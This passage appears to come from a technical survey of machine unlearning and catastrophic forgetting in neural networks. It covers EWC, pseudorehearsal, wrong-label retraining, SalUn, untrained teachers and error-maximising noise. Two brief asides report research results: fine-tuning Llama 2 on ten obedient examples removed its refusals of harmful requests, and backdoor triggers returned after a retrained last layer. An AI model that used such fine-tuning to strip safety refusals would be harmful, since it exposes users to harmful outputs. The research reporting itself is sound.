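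With n = 4 and r = 0.1, the average of W moves 92% of the way to the identity in 100 steps. The average output for a pattern unrelated to x is then 0.92 times the pattern, whereas the module originally returned zero. The module stays in the chain and now resonates with x and almost everything else. It still responds to x, but its weights gradually lose any sign that x was special, because the identity matrix is the same whatever the module once stored.

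Forgetting by learning noise therefore needs limited capacity, wrong targets or disturbed weights. Limited capacity makes patterns compete. A linear module with one hidden neuron can reproduce patterns along only one direction, so repeated training on a single noise pattern will turn that direction away from x. If the noise is fresh at every step and spread evenly over all directions, no direction is better than any other on average, and x disappears only through random drift.

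Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found that multilayer networks trained on items in sequence rapidly forgot well-learned information. Their ability to tell studied items from new ones also either declined or rose and fell as they learned more. A module that learns noise could have both problems.

Thaler's system normally restores the weights after each disturbance, so any lasting loss has to come from what the module learns while they are disturbed. Training toward the original pattern x corrects the disturbance, but training the module on its own disturbed output causes random errors to accumulate in the restored weights. With r = 0.1 and errors of typical length 0.5, the accumulated noise becomes as large as x after about 400 steps. The average output is still x, however, so in a large module someone with a copy of the pattern could detect it beneath the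 noise.

Thaler uses a related procedure to build chains of modules. A disturbed module trains to connect the pattern it received with its own altered output, and so comes to link two other modules. It loses its original memory as a side effect of learning this new association.

### Measurements of spoiled reconstruction

Thaler reports an experiment on the ability of 10,000 modules to classify an input together, but it did not involve forgetting. Each module had eight inputs, four hidden neurons and eight outputs, and had learned randomly generated bytes. When a byte arrived, a monitor displayed every module's reconstruction error as a shade of grey. A camera read the display, and the thalamobot converted the shades into an output. Imagination Engines refers to "cumulative cycles of learning and unlearning" in DABUS but gives no measurements of them. No published test of either chain-breaking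 method appears to exist, and the term "naughto-associative" seems not to be used outside Thaler's patent.

A proper test would need more than the reconstruction error. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) proved that a linear autoencoder perfectly reproduces some patterns arbitrarily far from its training data. Autoencoders are autoassociative networks that usually compress their input through a narrow hidden layer. In a linear autoencoder, this layer preserves a few directions, and any pattern made up only of those directions passes through unchanged.

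The problem also occurs in nonlinear networks. Bouman and Heskes trained a network with only two units in its narrowest layer on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7. They constructed an image that resembled none of the digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. Such failures appeared only in some runs, depending on the random starting weights and the choice of digits. A low error after an attempt at forgetting may therefore mean that the network generalises to the pattern rather than still storing it.

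The closest experiment to Thaler's inverted target is in *Limiting the Reconstruction Capability of Generative Neural Network using Negative Learning* (Munawar, Vinayavekhin and De Magistris, 2017). The three IBM researchers alternated ordinary training on wanted images with gradient ascent on unwanted ones. Gradient ascent raises the network's error on the unwanted images but, unlike an inverted target, doesn't specify what the network should output instead.

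In the linear module, reversed training does nothing if the module reproduces x perfectly, because there is no error to increase. If c starts at 0.99 and r is 0.1, the error grows by 10% at each step, and c falls to −0.17 after 50 steps and about −137 after 100. Training on the inverted target changes c from the first step and never takes it below −1. Munawar and colleagues used a network with bounded outputs and kept returning to the wanted images, which limits this kind of runaway change.

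An ordinary autoencoder trained on handwritten digits other than 3 and 5 still reproduced 3s and 5s fairly accurately. With reversed training on those two digits, the network turned them into shapes closer to the other digits but still reproduced 6s and 8s, which share many strokes with 3s and 5s. The method also greatly improved results in a run with only 1,000 unwanted images and about 50,000 wanted ones, which used five rounds of reversed training for each ordinary round.

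Reversed training on 3s and 5s affected more than those digits. An ordinary autoencoder could reproduce random shapes unlike any digit, but the network given reversed training could not. This helped with anomaly detection, since nobody can list every possible anomaly in advance, but it would be a side effect to watch in targeted forgetting, because the method also removed abilities that nobody had chosen to remove.

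Munawar and colleagues also trained a network to reproduce patches of road and to fail on 500 photographs of other things. They measured how often a randomly chosen photograph of something else had a higher reconstruction error than a randomly chosen patch of road. Reversed training raised this figure from about 87.5% to 96%. *Deep Visual Anomaly detection with Negative Learning* (2021) uses the same principle and changes only the loss on abnormal images. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) cites another unlearning method for anomaly detectors, which its developers tested on autoencoders and other models.

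These experiments show that training can spoil chosen reconstructions while preserving others, but their goal differs from deleting data. The ordinary autoencoder that had never seen a 3 or a 5 shows how a network retrained without those digits would behave, and it reproduced them well. Making a network fail on them therefore goes beyond removing the examples' influence. Thaler's inverted target also aims for failure, which suits a designer who wants to break a chain. Someone deleting a private record would want the network's error on it to look ordinary, since an unusually high error could reveal which record the network had been trained to reject.

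## How targeted forgetting differs from catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks also forget when nobody intends them to. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen used an experiment with simple addition to show how quickly this can happen. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) credits their paper and Ratcliff's work on recognition memory with drawing attention to the problem.

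### An experiment with addition

McCloskey and Cohen first taught a multilayer network the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1. Once it answered all of them correctly, they trained it only on the 17 sums that include a 2. Within five rounds, accuracy on the sums with a 1 had fallen from 100% to 20%. After another five rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. In the early rounds, accuracy fell even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets.

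People forget more slowly than neural networks in comparable experiments. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood taught volunteers to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. The volunteers forgot the original pairs gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task. The network could produce almost none of the original pairs after an amount of training that left people with about half of them. The network easily learned both lists when it trained on them together, so it had enough capacity for both. Changing the number of hidden neurons or the learning rate didn't solve the problem.

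### Why training leaves the old task unprotected

While the network learns the sums with a 2, its loss measures only the errors on those sums. Let g_new be the gradient of this loss and g_old the gradient of the loss on the old sums. A small step of size η on the new task changes the old loss by about

−η (g_old · g_new).

The old error therefore rises when the two gradients point in opposing directions. At the end of training on the old task, g_old is close to zero, so the first small steps barely raise the old error. As the weights move further away, both the old error and g_old grow. Following g_old would lead back to the old answers, but training on the new task never calculates it. French describes "weight cliffs", places where even a small move badly disrupts earlier learning.

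For example, suppose a network has two weights and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With weights (1, 0), it correctly outputs 1 for the input (1, 0). It then trains only on the input (1, 1), with a target of 0. Gradient descent changes both weights equally and stops at (0.5, −0.5). The output for the new input is now correct, but the output for the old one has fallen to 0.5. The weights (1, −1) would give the correct output for both inputs, but the loss covers only the new input and is zero for either pair of weights.

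### Four points of comparison

Targeted forgetting uses the same kind of weight change for a different purpose.

| | Catastrophic forgetting | Targeted forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To learn something new, with forgetting as a side effect | To lose chosen associations |
| Selectivity | Depends on how the new examples happen to overlap with the old ones | The trainer chooses a forget set, although overlap can spread the damage |
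| Protection of other knowledge | None, unless the trainer adds it | Usually further training on the retain set or limits on changes to important weights |
| Test of success | High accuracy on the old task shows that the network has avoided forgetting | A match with a retrained reference, both in the outputs and inside the network |

The main difference between the tests is what counts as forgetting. For a researcher trying to prevent catastrophic forgetting, measuring accuracy on the old task is enough, because a network that gives wrong answers is no use for that task. Accuracy isn't enough for someone who has to delete data. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) argues that a network can fail at a task while its weights still hold information about the task's data.

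Under Golatkar and colleagues' definition of forgetting, anything an attacker could calculate from the weights should follow the same distribution as it would for a network that never saw the forget set. Replacing all the weights with fixed numbers would meet this condition, so they also require the error on the retain set to stay low.

They also tried to use accidental forgetting as a method of deletion by training image classifiers further on the retain set alone, with a slightly raised learning rate. On a set of photographs of ten celebrities, the network still correctly classified every image of the person it was supposed to forget, while a retrained network misclassified them all. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the error on the forgotten class rose only to 10%, compared with 100% after retraining.

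The classifiers already labelled the retained images correctly, so by the gradient formula the new gradients were probably small, which may be why so little happened. McCloskey and Cohen's network, by contrast, had to learn new answers to similar questions. Leaving data out of later training therefore doesn't reliably make a network forget it.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017 to protect old tasks. The method adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

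L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ\*)².

Here wᵢ\* is the value of weight i after training on the old task, Fᵢ is its estimated importance to that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as a weight moves away from its old value, and it grows faster for weights that matter more to the old task.

The importance of weight wᵢ is Fᵢ, the matching diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. To estimate Fᵢ, the trainer gives the network an old input and draws an answer from the network's own probabilities. The trainer then takes the derivative of that answer's log-probability with respect to wᵢ, which measures how strongly the weight affects the log-probability. Fᵢ is the average square of this derivative over many inputs. Near the end of training, the Fisher matrix approximates the curvature of the old loss, so the penalty estimates how much a change in the weights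 would increase that loss.

In the two-weight example, w₂ had no effect on the old answer because its input was 0. With squared error, the importances are therefore 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. Any positive λ now leads training to (1, −1), where both answers are correct.

EWC is less accurate when the effect of changing one weight depends on changes to the others. Suppose the old input is (1, 1), the new one is (1, −1) and the weights start at (0.5, 0.5). Moving the weights to (1, 0) would raise the new output from 0 to its target of 1 without changing the old output. But EWC penalises both changes because it treats each weight separately. With λ = 2, the new output reaches only 0.5.

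### Replay, with or without the old data

Replay, also called rehearsal, mixes old examples into the new training, which adds the missing gradient g_old to every step. According to French, researchers tried many methods of choosing which old examples to mix in, and every method reduced forgetting.

In 1995 Anthony Robins found a way to rehearse without any old data. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these pairs, which he called pseudopatterns, into the new training data. Because the targets are the network's own earlier outputs, training on these noise inputs preserves the network's behavior instead of erasing it. *Catastrophic Forgetting and the Pseudorehearsal Solution in Hopfield Networks* (McCallum, 2007) extended the technique to Hopfield networks and compared it with unlearning. The best version stored 0.3 patterns per neuron, about twice the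 Hebbian limit.

French notes that pseudopatterns protect old knowledge less well than the original examples do. A linear network shows one reason. If new training changes the weight matrix by Δ, rehearsing an input z adds an error of |Δz|². For random inputs spread evenly over all directions, the average error is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of Δ. Rehearsing pseudopatterns therefore penalizes all changes of the same size equally, even those that don't affect the output for any old example, while rehearsing real examples penalizes only changes that affect their outputs.

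Targeted forgetting methods protect the retain set in both ways. Golatkar and colleagues use the Fisher matrix of the retained data to decide where noise in the weights will do the least harm. Selective Amnesia, a method for image generators, combines EWC with replay of generated images.

### Savings after accidental forgetting

In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much time he saved when he relearned material he had forgotten. Hetherington and Seidenberg applied the same idea to neural networks in 1989, in an early form of the relearning test. They found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn the old associations very quickly. French adds that later work found cases of catastrophic forgetting in which relearning saved no time.

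Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, had already found a related effect. They trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary patterns until it reproduced them perfectly. They then trained it on five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on only 50 of the old pairs, its performance on the other 50 at first improved almost as much. Even retraining on 10 pairs improved performance on the remaining 90. The pairs were random, so the retrained pairs contained no information about the others.

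Hinton and Plaut explain that each association is spread over many weights. Learning the new pairs moves all those weights, and retraining on any of the old pairs moves them partway back. Their network also had a second set of weights that faded over time, but they note that the explanation doesn't depend on them.

They calculated the size of the effect for a simpler network with no hidden layer, after adding random Gaussian noise to its weights. With 0s and 1s equally common in the inputs, retraining on one association improves another by an average of 0.25 times as much. If the network retrains on k associations, an association outside that group improves by

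0.25k / (1 + 0.25(k − 1))

times as much as one inside it. This ratio is 0.94 for k = 50 and 0.77 for k = 10. It applies only to the start of retraining and then declines. The calculation also shows that noise in the weights can leave associations recoverable, and that someone with a few of the forgotten records might be able to bring back others.

Hopfield networks lose access to memories in a similar way when they store too many patterns. Clark (2026) found in *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* that an overloaded network can briefly recall a stored pattern even when it can't settle into it.

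### Language models whose old answers return

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using invented biographies so that they knew exactly which facts the model had learned. They trained a language model on statements about 100,000 fictitious people, with details such as birthdays and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

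To find out what remained, they retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. This restored accuracy to nearly 100% after the first 150 steps, and still restored 96% at the end of training, after 62,500 steps. A model that had never learned the facts in the test half would have scored close to zero, because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. Judged against a retrained reference, most of the old facts were hidden rather than removed.

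Zheng and colleagues attribute the sudden drop to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of question. They also report that Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, stopped refusing harmful requests after training on ten examples that gave it an obedient identity. Training on ten refusals brought its safety score back up from 0% to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the refusal behaviour had survived, because ten refusals might also teach it to a model that never had it.

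EWC did little to prevent the drop in the biography experiment. Final accuracy on the old questions was 13% with EWC and 11% with no protection. A higher penalty reduced accuracy on the new questions without helping the old ones. Zheng and colleagues found that EWC's importance scores barely identified the lower layers, where the harmful changes began. Freezing these layers raised accuracy on the old questions to 44%. Replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%, but replaying examples generated by the model raised it to only 19%. Fewer than a fifth of those examples were valid, distinct and faithful to the original data.

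### One shared shift and many separate losses

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case in which old facts returned without retraining on them. They trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people whose answers came from separate lists (the groups shared no hometowns, for example). They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second group's list. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

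Their explanation extends the outer-product picture. Questions of the same kind have similar input vectors, so any two of them overlap by some amount α. Early in the new training, every example pushes the model toward the same list of answers. These pushes add up and move the hidden activations of all the old facts by roughly

−ηα × (average gradient for the new facts)

at each step. Suppose the model gives Rome, the correct answer to an old question, a score of 5, Paris a score of 3 and every city on the new list a score of 1. If the shared shift adds 6 to each new city, they all overtake Rome, but Rome still leads Paris. Subtracting the shift restores the right answer.

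The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales the transformer's activations to a standard size. After rescaling, a large shared shift shrinks the part of the activations specific to each fact. This helps at first, while the model's specific guesses about the new people are wrong. Once the model has learned their individual answers, the shift interferes with them and training reduces it. Meanwhile, small changes to individual old facts accumulate and cause the slow decline.

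Palit and colleagues confirmed the explanation by subtracting the average change in the scores, which eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. They then trained OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, on new facts and removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

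The old facts partly recovered on their own when OLMo learned arbitrary facts about invented people, but not when it learned the manufacturers of real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that the type of product hints at its manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training never undoes it. The two sets of facts also differed in other ways, and the team tested only one pretrained model. Removing the strongest direction still brought back most of the old facts in both cases.

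### What this implies for deliberate overwriting

These experiments show that a sudden drop in accuracy is weak evidence that knowledge has been removed. This matters for targeted methods because they rely on short training runs, and Zheng and colleagues found that 150 training steps could ruin a model's answers while leaving nearly all the facts recoverable.

The risk seems greatest when every example in the forget set pushes the weights in the same direction. If a trainer gives wrong labels to a whole class of images, every image lowers the score of that class, and the images usually produce similar hidden activations. Much of the weight change may then be one shared shift. Raising the learning rate won't necessarily help. In Palit and colleagues' transformer, a higher rate deepened the collapse, but part of the extra forgetting also reversed.

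However, training on new people affects an old fact only through the overlap between the new inputs and the old one, whereas a method that trains on the forget set directly changes the outputs for those inputs, including the part specific to each example. In the linear module from the previous section, this can remove a pattern completely. Results on accidental forgetting therefore show what can go wrong with deliberate overwriting, but they don't prove that overwriting only hides associations.

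Hinton and Plaut's result suggests that replaying retained examples to protect them can pull the weights back toward their old values and revive forgotten associations along with the wanted ones. The trainer can counter this by continuing to train on the forget set's wrong targets during replay, but once that stops, later training for an unrelated purpose could bring the associations back. Zheng and colleagues observed such rebounds when they trained a Llama 3 model on eight tasks in sequence. Its accuracy on earlier tasks sometimes fell to zero and then rose again during later ones.

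Relearning tests should train the network on one part of the forget set and measure recovery on the rest. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, any recovery on the held-out part must come from the old weights. For a class of images, some of the recovery may be ordinary learning, so the result still needs comparing with a retrained reference.

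## Retraining classifiers on wrong labels and untrained teachers

A classifier trains on class labels, so the simplest corrupted target for it is a wrong label. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2021), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, used wrong labels to help companies comply with deletion requests under European privacy law. They made a classifier forget a whole class by giving each image in the class a random wrong label and briefly continuing training. To make it forget individual images, they replaced each one in the training data with a few wrongly labelled copies.

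They tested the method on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, using datasets that included CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. Accuracy on the forgotten class was very low within two epochs (passes through the training data) and almost zero after five, while accuracy on the other classes stayed high. When they instead continued training without the forgotten class, the network still recognised about 40% of that class's images after ten epochs.

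Graves and colleagues also ran two privacy attacks. One of them, model inversion, starts from a nearly blank image and adjusts it until the network assigns it to a chosen class, which can reveal what the class looks like. They tried this on a network that had learned handwritten digits and then had to forget the digit 3. The attack produced nothing useful after one epoch of training on wrong labels, but it still produced a somewhat recognisable digit after ten epochs of training without any 3s. The researchers judged these images by eye because they had no good numerical measure.

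The other attack, membership inference, uses a network's outputs to infer whether a particular example was in its training data. On CIFAR-100, it initially identified 97.5% of a chosen set of training images. After one epoch of training with wrong labels, it identified none. Continued training without the images also reduced the figure, to 9% after one epoch and zero after three. The results include no network trained from scratch without the images, so they don't show whether zero is the right value. Graves and colleagues warn that neither accuracy nor these attacks measure how much information a network has kept.

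### Subtracting logged updates

In the same paper's "amnesiac" method, the owner records during training which examples were in each batch and how the batch changed the weights. To make the model forget an example, the owner subtracts the changes made by every batch that contained it, without using corrupted targets.

Subtracting a batch's change is inexact, unlike subtracting a pattern from a Hebbian network, because each change in gradient training depends on the weights at the time. Suppose a network's only weight starts at 0 and each batch moves it halfway to that batch's target. Batches with targets 1, −1 and 1 change the weight by 0.5, −0.75 and 0.625, so it ends at 0.375. Subtracting the second change gives 1.125, but training on only the first and third batches would have given 0.75. The third change was larger because it partly reversed the second, and the subtraction leaves that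 extra increase in place.

The error is small if the forgotten examples appeared in few batches. Graves and colleagues found that accuracy stayed close to its original level when they undid at most 1% of the batches. Removing a CIFAR-100 class meant undoing about 6%, which hurt performance on the other classes until a little more training restored it. Almost every batch of handwritten digits contained a 3, so they cut the number of 3s in the training data to 100. Images reconstructed from the resulting network by model inversion were dark and jumbled but still hinted at the digit's shape. They recommend the method for deleting a few records, and wrong labels for larger deletions. Later papers sometimes use the name "Amnesiac" for the wrong-label method, which can make their comparisons confusing.

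### Imitating an untrained network

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, replaced the wrong labels with the outputs of a network that had learned nothing. The network that has to forget, called the student, starts as a copy of the original. On the forget set it learns to match an "incompetent teacher", which is a network with random weights. On the retain set it learns to match a "competent teacher", which is the original network. The loss for an example x is

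L(x) = (1 − l) KL(T_c(x) ‖ S(x)) + l KL(T_i(x) ‖ S(x)),

where S, T_c and T_i are the class probabilities from the student, the competent teacher and the incompetent teacher. The switch l is 1 for examples in the forget set and 0 for the rest. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of tₖ log(tₖ/sₖ) over all classes k, which is zero when the student's probabilities s equal the teacher's probabilities t.

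An untrained teacher network gives all the classes roughly equal probability, so the average training step is almost the same as with fresh random labels, but without the variation that comes from drawing labels at random. Chundawat and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the network with a generator that gave every class equal probability plus a little noise.

For their main test, they merged the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones, such as people and vehicles. They made a ResNet-18 forget one of the original classes within a broader one, using one epoch and 30% of the retain set. Accuracy on the retain set fell by about one percentage point or less in the three cases below. Each cell gives the values for the original network, a retrained reference and the student, in that order.

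| Forgotten class | Accuracy on it (%) | Membership attack probability | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 82 / 3 / 2 | 0.98 / 0.52 / 0.00 | 0.87 / 0.93 / 0.99 |
| Baby | 93 / 82 / 77 | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.58 | 0.84 / 0.87 / 0.98 |
| Sea | 97 / 83 / 84 | 0.99 / 0.88 / 0.42 | 0.84 / 0.87 / 0.98 |

The retrained network still classified 82% of babies as people, because its training data included boys, girls, men and women. The student came close to the reference on accuracy in all three cases, but not on the membership attack. Chundawat and colleagues treat a lower attack probability as better, but a network trained without rockets scored 0.52 and the student scored 0.00. The student's outputs for rockets therefore differed from that network's.

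The last column is a measure that Chundawat and colleagues introduced, the zero-retrain-forgetting score:

ZRF = 1 − average of JS(M(x), T_i(x)) over the forget set.

M is the network under test. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two sets of probabilities from their midpoint. The score is close to 1 when the network's outputs on the forget set look like those of an untrained network.

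Chundawat and colleagues explain that the ideal value is the score of a retrained network rather than 1, since a retrained network may still recognise much of the forget set. Because the measure is meant to avoid retraining, they suggest using the score on test images instead. By this standard, the student's 0.99 for rockets is too high compared with the reference's 0.93, although they present it as a sign of effective forgetting.

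The score also doesn't show whether the network's answers are right. If the untrained teacher gives ten classes equal probability, a network that gives one class all the probability scores 0.24 (with logarithms to base 2), whether or not that class is correct.

### Changing only the most sensitive weights

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, returned to random wrong labels but restricted which weights could change. SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, first computes the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set, using the correct labels. A weight with a large gradient has a strong effect on that loss. The method builds a mask from these gradients:

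mᵢ = 1 if |gᵢ| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise,

where gᵢ is the gradient for weight i. Fan and colleagues usually set the threshold γ to the median, so that half the weights can change. The network then trains on

average loss on the forget set with wrong labels + α × average loss on the retain set with correct labels,

and any weight with a mask value of 0 keeps its original value. The number α sets how strongly training protects the retain set.

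In the main test, a ResNet-18 had to forget a random 10% of its CIFAR-10 training images. The membership column gives the share of forgotten images that an attack classified as never used in training.

| | Forget set accuracy (%) | Retain set accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Classified as never used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 94.76 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 12.88 |
| Random labels | 92.39 | 99.67 | 92.83 | 37.36 |
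| SalUn | 97.15 | 99.62 | 93.93 | 14.39 |

Training on plain random labels brought accuracy on the forget set close to the reference, but made almost three times as many of those images look unused in training as in the reference. SalUn mostly removed this difference. Averaged over the four measures, it differed from the reference by 1.15 percentage points, compared with 7.15 for plain random labels. SalUn took under 3 minutes, compared with 43 minutes for retraining.

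When the network had to forget half of its training data, SalUn's average gap rose to 2.65 points and its accuracy on the retain set fell to 94.28%. When the task was to forget a whole class, SalUn reduced accuracy on that class to 0.09%, compared with 10.67% for plain random labels.

SalUn's mask may not work by finding the weights that store the forgotten class. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* compares the mask with a random mask of the same size and with no mask, keeping everything else the same. A removed class was equally easy to recover from the hidden activations in all three cases. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared gradient was in the last layers before any masking, so all three versions mainly changed the same part of the network. SalUn also chose largely the same weights for different classes. These experiments removed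 whole classes and examined hidden activations, so the mask could still improve outputs when random images are removed, as Fan and colleagues reported.

### How the methods rank in later comparisons

The benchmark *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods on five datasets and two types of network. Each method was tested on forgetting a random 10% of the training images, with 300 trials to tune its settings. One ranking counted how often a method was among the closest to the retrained reference in accuracy, and another counted how often it was among the most resistant to a membership attack.

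Six methods ranked above SalUn on accuracy and five on membership. On both measures, eight ranked above a version of random labels that draws new labels at every epoch. The untrained teacher did worst of the three, with 11 methods ahead of it on accuracy and 12 on membership. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, accuracy on the forget set was 68% for the untrained teacher, 55% for random labels and 49% for SalUn, compared with 55% for the reference.

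Further training on the retain set alone tied for first place on accuracy, even though Graves and colleagues had found it far too slow. The results probably differ mainly because of the choice of forget set. A method that forgets randomly chosen images only has to reduce accuracy on them to the level of unseen images, whereas removing a whole class requires much larger changes.

More recent papers still use SalUn as a baseline. In tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that SalUn had the smallest average gap of nine earlier methods when the network forgot 10% of the data. SalUn's gap was 1.21 points in that test but 3.91 when the network forgot half. *AMUN* (2025) reports SalUn gaps of 1.44 and 1.36 on the same two tasks, and smaller gaps for its own method. The disagreement about the larger deletion suggests that SalUn's results depend heavily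 on the settings and the membership attack.

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) tested SalUn and random labels on a harder task, forgetting 100 classes at once, and both failed. Accuracy on the retain set fell to 14.3% with random labels and 22.1% with SalUn, compared with 76.0% for the retrained reference. Another method, DUCK, kept 74.6%, so the task was feasible.

### A wrong label as a new association

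Training on a fixed wrong label teaches the network to associate the input with that label. The network can often learn this by changing only its last layer.

For example, suppose the hidden layers of a three-class classifier turn every cat image into the activations (1, 0, 0), every dog image into (0, 1, 0) and every truck image into (0, 0, 1). The last layer has one row of weights per class, and a class's score is the dot product of its row with the activations. The cat row is (1, 0, 0), so cat images score 1 for "cat". They score 0 for the other classes.

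If the trainer labels half the cat images "dog" and the other half "truck", changing the cat row to (−10, 0, 0) is almost enough to minimize the loss. Cat images then score −10 for "cat" and 0 for each of the others, so the network gives "dog" and "truck" nearly equal probability. Images of dogs and trucks get the same scores as before. The hidden layers haven't changed, so restoring the cat row would immediately let the network recognize cats again.

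To lower the loss further, the network would have to learn which cat images are labeled "dog" and which are labeled "truck". This requires telling individual images in the forget set apart, so training for a long time on fixed labels could make the network store more about each image than it did originally.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, show that real classifiers can behave much like this example. Late in training, each class's activations tend to gather around their average, and the class's row in the last layer points in the direction of that average. Assuming this pattern, they prove that changing the last layer alone can make accuracy on a class negligible while preserving accuracy on the others. In experiments, several forgetting methods gave similar outputs even when only the last layer could change. After random labels or SalUn had changed the whole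 network, the rows for forgotten classes no longer matched the activations, but a linear probe could still identify the classes.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar result with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer. A simplified version of SalUn cut the attack's success rate to 1.4% or less on CIFAR-10, but training a new last layer on the same hidden activations raised the rate back to between 79% and 100%.

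### When low accuracy gives the deletion away

A network that gives too many wrong answers on the forget set can reveal which examples its owner tried to delete. Chundawat and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, a term for drawing attention to something by trying to hide it. They demonstrated it with a small network trained to recognise epileptic seizures, which then had to forget 50 randomly chosen examples. The original network classified 98% of these examples correctly, and a network retrained without them classified 70% correctly. Training on random labels reduced the original network's accuracy on them to 30%, while using the untrained teacher reduced it to 74%.

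A person with copies of the 50 records could easily notice the difference. A network that has never seen them and gets each one right with probability 0.7 should get about 35 right, with a standard deviation of about 3. The network trained on random labels got 15 right, more than six standard deviations below that. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) likewise notes that a network with poor accuracy on a random forget set differs statistically from a retrained one.

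A classifier's confidence can also reveal a deletion. Suppose a ten-class classifier has learned a fixed wrong label for a cat photograph and gives that label a probability of 0.97. If the other nine classes share the rest equally, "cat" has a probability of 0.003 and the loss on the correct label is 5.7. A retrained network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1.

### Softer targets

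Spreading the target over several classes avoids teaching the model a confident wrong answer. The untrained teacher does this, as do random labels if the trainer draws new ones throughout training. According to Cadet and colleagues, the winner of a 2023 unlearning competition used equal class probabilities as the target for the forget set and also trained further on the retain set. In their benchmark, this method tied with SalUn on accuracy, but nine methods resisted the membership attack better.

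Equal probabilities are the wrong target for most individual photographs. In the ten-class example, they give a loss of 2.3 on the correct label, below 5.7 but far above 0.1. Even when the network must forget a whole class, one trained without cats would probably label many cat photographs as dogs instead of treating the remaining classes as equally likely. The correct target is the retrained reference's output, which nobody knows without retraining.

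A teacher with a little training can approximate that output. Chundawat and colleagues trained an incompetent teacher for one epoch on half of the retain set, so it had learned something about the retained classes but nothing from the forgotten one. This lowered the divergence between the student's outputs and the reference's from 0.04 to 0.02 for rockets, but raised it from 0.04 to 0.08 for mushrooms. The extra training also reduced the method's speed from 70 times that of retraining to about 20 times.

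Even with better targets, the network can make all the changes in its last layer. In the classifier with cats, dogs and trucks, setting the cat row to (0, 0, 0) gives cat images a score of 0 for every class. All three classes then have equal probability, which matches a uniform target, but the hidden layers stay the same. Gao and colleagues propose preventing this by fixing each row of the last layer to the average activations of its class, so that training can change the answers only by changing the hidden activations. In their experiments, this substantially reduced how much of the forgotten class a linear probe could recover, while accuracy on the retain set stayed high.

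## Learned noise and a high learning rate to remove a class

Wrong labels, untrained teachers and SalUn all require the images the network has to forget, so an owner who has already deleted those images needs another method. Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021) proposed one in *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* for what they call the "zero-glance" setting, in which the owner can't use the deleted data even to make the network forget it. Their example is a company that has erased a person's photographs and must now remove that person from its face recognition network.

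Unlearning with Single Pass Impair and Repair (UNSIR) keeps the label of the class to be forgotten but replaces its images with noise, unlike methods that train on real images with wrong labels. The owner first optimises the noise to maximise the network's error on it. In the impair step, the network trains briefly on this noise, labelled as the class to be forgotten, together with some retained images. In the repair step, it trains on the retained images alone.

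### Optimising the noise

The noise N is an array of numbers with the same dimensions as an input image, and it starts as random draws from a normal distribution. The network's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the entries of N to minimise

−L(f(N), y) + λ‖N‖,

where f is the original network, y is the class to be forgotten, L is the usual classification loss and ‖N‖ is the size of the noise. Minimising −L produces an input that the network considers very unlikely to belong to the class. Tarun and colleagues call the result error-maximising noise.

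The second term keeps the noise from growing too large. Without it, according to the paper, the network would learn to associate large pixel values with the forgotten class. In a test with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the retained classes ended at 67.03% with λ = 0 and 70.96% with λ = 10. The paper's standard setting is λ = 0.1.

### Why optimised noise works better than random noise

A linear classifier shows how training a network to call something an airplane can make it forget airplanes. Suppose the classifier gives an input x the score w·x and turns the score into a probability of "airplane" with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). If w = (2, 0), a real airplane at (1, 0) has a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Among inputs of length 1, the one with the highest error for the label "airplane" is n = (−1, 0), which has a probability of 0.12.

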